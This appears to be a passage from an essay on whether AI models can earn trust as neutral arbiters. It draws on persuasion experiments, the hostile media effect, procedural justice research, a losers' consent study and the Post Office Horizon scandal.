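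Both versions of the stronger warning contained only true statements. Anyone who wants to discredit an assistant can probably find similar facts, since large AI companies deal with politicians of all parties. A minister whose inflation figure ChatGPT had contradicted could bring up Altman's donations instead of discussing the figure. Some listeners would be right to become more careful, because a company's political ties are relevant to how far people should trust its product, but the donations are not evidence about whether the inflation figure is correct.

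Even so, ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect after the stronger warning. But the conversations were short and were about economic policy. People might resist persuasion much more in a dispute about an election or a court ruling that affects them, especially after hearing the same warning from politicians for months.

Slant seemed to matter less in the partisan chatbot experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. Researchers gave GPT-5.1 a left or right slant by restricting its news sources and telling it to reflect a political outlook. Participants saw examples of each chatbot's sources, such as *The Guardian* or Breitbart, and most recognised its slant. A correct verdict still raised trust in a true headline by about one point on a five-point scale, and lowered trust in a false one by about 0.8.

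Perhaps people resist an assistant less when nobody has explicitly warned them about it and when the claim is a headline they have no stake in. It may also have helped that the chatbots cited several sources, often including a fact-checking site. But an assistant's name alone can make some people resist, since reactions to fact-checks split by party when people learned that Grok had written them.

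Participants in the first experiment also had to use both chatbots. Participants in the second could choose, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This suggests that people may seldom use an assistant that leans the other way, even if it could change their minds.

### Why a fair answer can look biased

People can see bias even when there is none. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. This was an early demonstration of the hostile media effect. Someone who believes nearly all the good arguments are on their side will find equal space for both sides unfair.

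The effect seems to depend on how many people the source might influence. Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave people on both sides of the debate over genetically modified food the same text. Readers tended to see it as hostile when they thought it was a newspaper article, but not when they thought it was a student's essay. If the same is true of assistants, a partisan might tolerate a verdict in a private chat but resent it as a public reply from Grok. An assistant could also seem more biased as more people came to rely on it, even if its answers stayed the same.

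Both sides mildly approved of the balanced answers in the PARETO study, so the hostile media effect doesn't make acceptance impossible. But because of that effect, complaints from both sides are poor evidence about an answer's quality. A fair verdict on the statistics chief's reinstatement might annoy both the president's supporters and opponents, but so might one that misstated the law and the facts.

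### Fair procedures and losers' consent

People will often accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. Those who felt the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see these authorities as legitimate, and feeling fairly treated mattered more than getting the outcome they wanted. Tyler's later work emphasizes four elements of fair treatment: voice (a chance to tell your side before the decision), neutrality (consistent rules and no favourites), respect, and trustworthy motives, which officials can show partly by explaining their decisions.

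An assistant lets the person asking tell their side at any length, answers politely and gives reasons. But the agency or neighbour they are arguing with isn't in the conversation to tell theirs, and the user can't see whether the assistant gives the other side the same answer. In court, each party can hear what the other tells the judge.

Fair procedures may also count for less when people feel strongly. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied reactions to the case of Elián González, a six-year-old whom US agents seized from relatives in Miami in 2000 so that he could return to his father. Moral convictions about where the boy belonged were better than earlier views of the government's procedures at predicting whether people thought the government had acted fairly. Disputes like this are among those that most need an arbiter both sides accept.

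Losers' consent means that people accept a decision as fair even though it went against them. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could help to produce it. Their 181 participants voted on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, then all saw a simulated result that went against them. An AI had first interviewed some of them for 45 minutes about their lives and views. Some explored a display of other participants' predicted positions and heard recordings of those participants describing their experiences. The study assigned these treatments separately, so some people had both and some had neither.

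The display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, which are large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though this result is less certain. The display didn't measurably change what people thought of the proposals, so they apparently trusted the decision more while still disagreeing with it.

The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on most other measures. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and took the loss harder. One person who gave an interview but didn't see the display said, "When it went my way... they must have listened". Giving people a voice may not help much if they can't see that it made a difference.

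It is doubtful whether these findings apply to an assistant that nobody chose as a judge. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, AI interviewed people and presented their stories, but the decision supposedly came from a majority vote, which most people already consider fair. The police and courts in Tyler's study also had legal authority, however they treated people. Fair treatment can strengthen an authority that people already recognise even if it cannot create one. Two people in an argument might be grateful to a passer-by who listened patiently and gave a well-reasoned opinion, but they would not feel bound by it.

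Someone who loses in court has to comply, so their consent spares everyone a longer fight. But someone who dislikes an assistant's verdict can ignore it or ask another assistant, and an agency that the verdict criticises can carry on as before. The two sides could fix part of this by agreeing in advance. For example, two neighbours who disagree over whether a planning notice was valid could give one assistant all their documents and promise to accept its answer. Their promise would give them a reason to stick to it, as with an arbitrator, but it wouldn't bind the council that issued the notice.

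A better verdict may not address what people dislike about institutions. The OECD found that trust was 47 percentage points higher among people who feel that the political system gives them a say than among those who don't. In a separate OECD analysis, 40% of people believed that elected officials "do not care about people like me". These findings don't show that feeling ignored causes distrust, since people who distrust the government for other reasons may conclude that it doesn't listen. But if a benefits applicant is angry because nobody at the agency would talk to them, an assistant's finding that the agency followed its rules is unlikely to restore their trust.

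### Winning trust and deserving it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, and that more trust is not a sensible goal in itself. In the experiments with slanted chatbots, participants trusted the chatbots' verdicts on true headlines whether or not those verdicts were right. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbot was right.

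A survey of trust can't show whether users can tell an assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones. If users accept 80% of each, they accept 64 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones. If they accept 90% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones, they accept 72 right and 8 wrong. The total is 80 either way, but the second group accepts half as many errors. A company that wants to deserve trust should help users notice its assistant's mistakes, for example by showing which evidence a verdict depends on, even if users then accept fewer verdicts overall.

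Distrust is reasonable when the assistant's owner has a stake in the answer. Users have reason to be wary of Grok's opinion about a regulator's dispute with xAI, or of America.gov's opinion about whether the president broke the law. An assistant may still answer such questions honestly, as America.gov did when it contradicted Trump on inflation, but users can't easily tell when it has stopped.

Someone with good grounds to doubt an institution can also reasonably distrust an assistant that relies on it. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Many had run local branches, and the Post Office insisted Horizon was reliable. In 2019 the High Court found bugs could have caused the shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions. An assistant in 2010 that relied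 on court judgments and the Post Office's statements would probably have told a convicted branch manager that the court was right. A manager who knew they had taken nothing would have been right to reject that answer, however neutral it sounded.

However, someone who accepts every verdict against an agency and rejects every one in its favour isn't being careful in this way. The branch manager had evidence that the assistant lacked. A person without such evidence can check their distrust by asking whether they would have accepted an answer from the same sources if it had criticised the agency.
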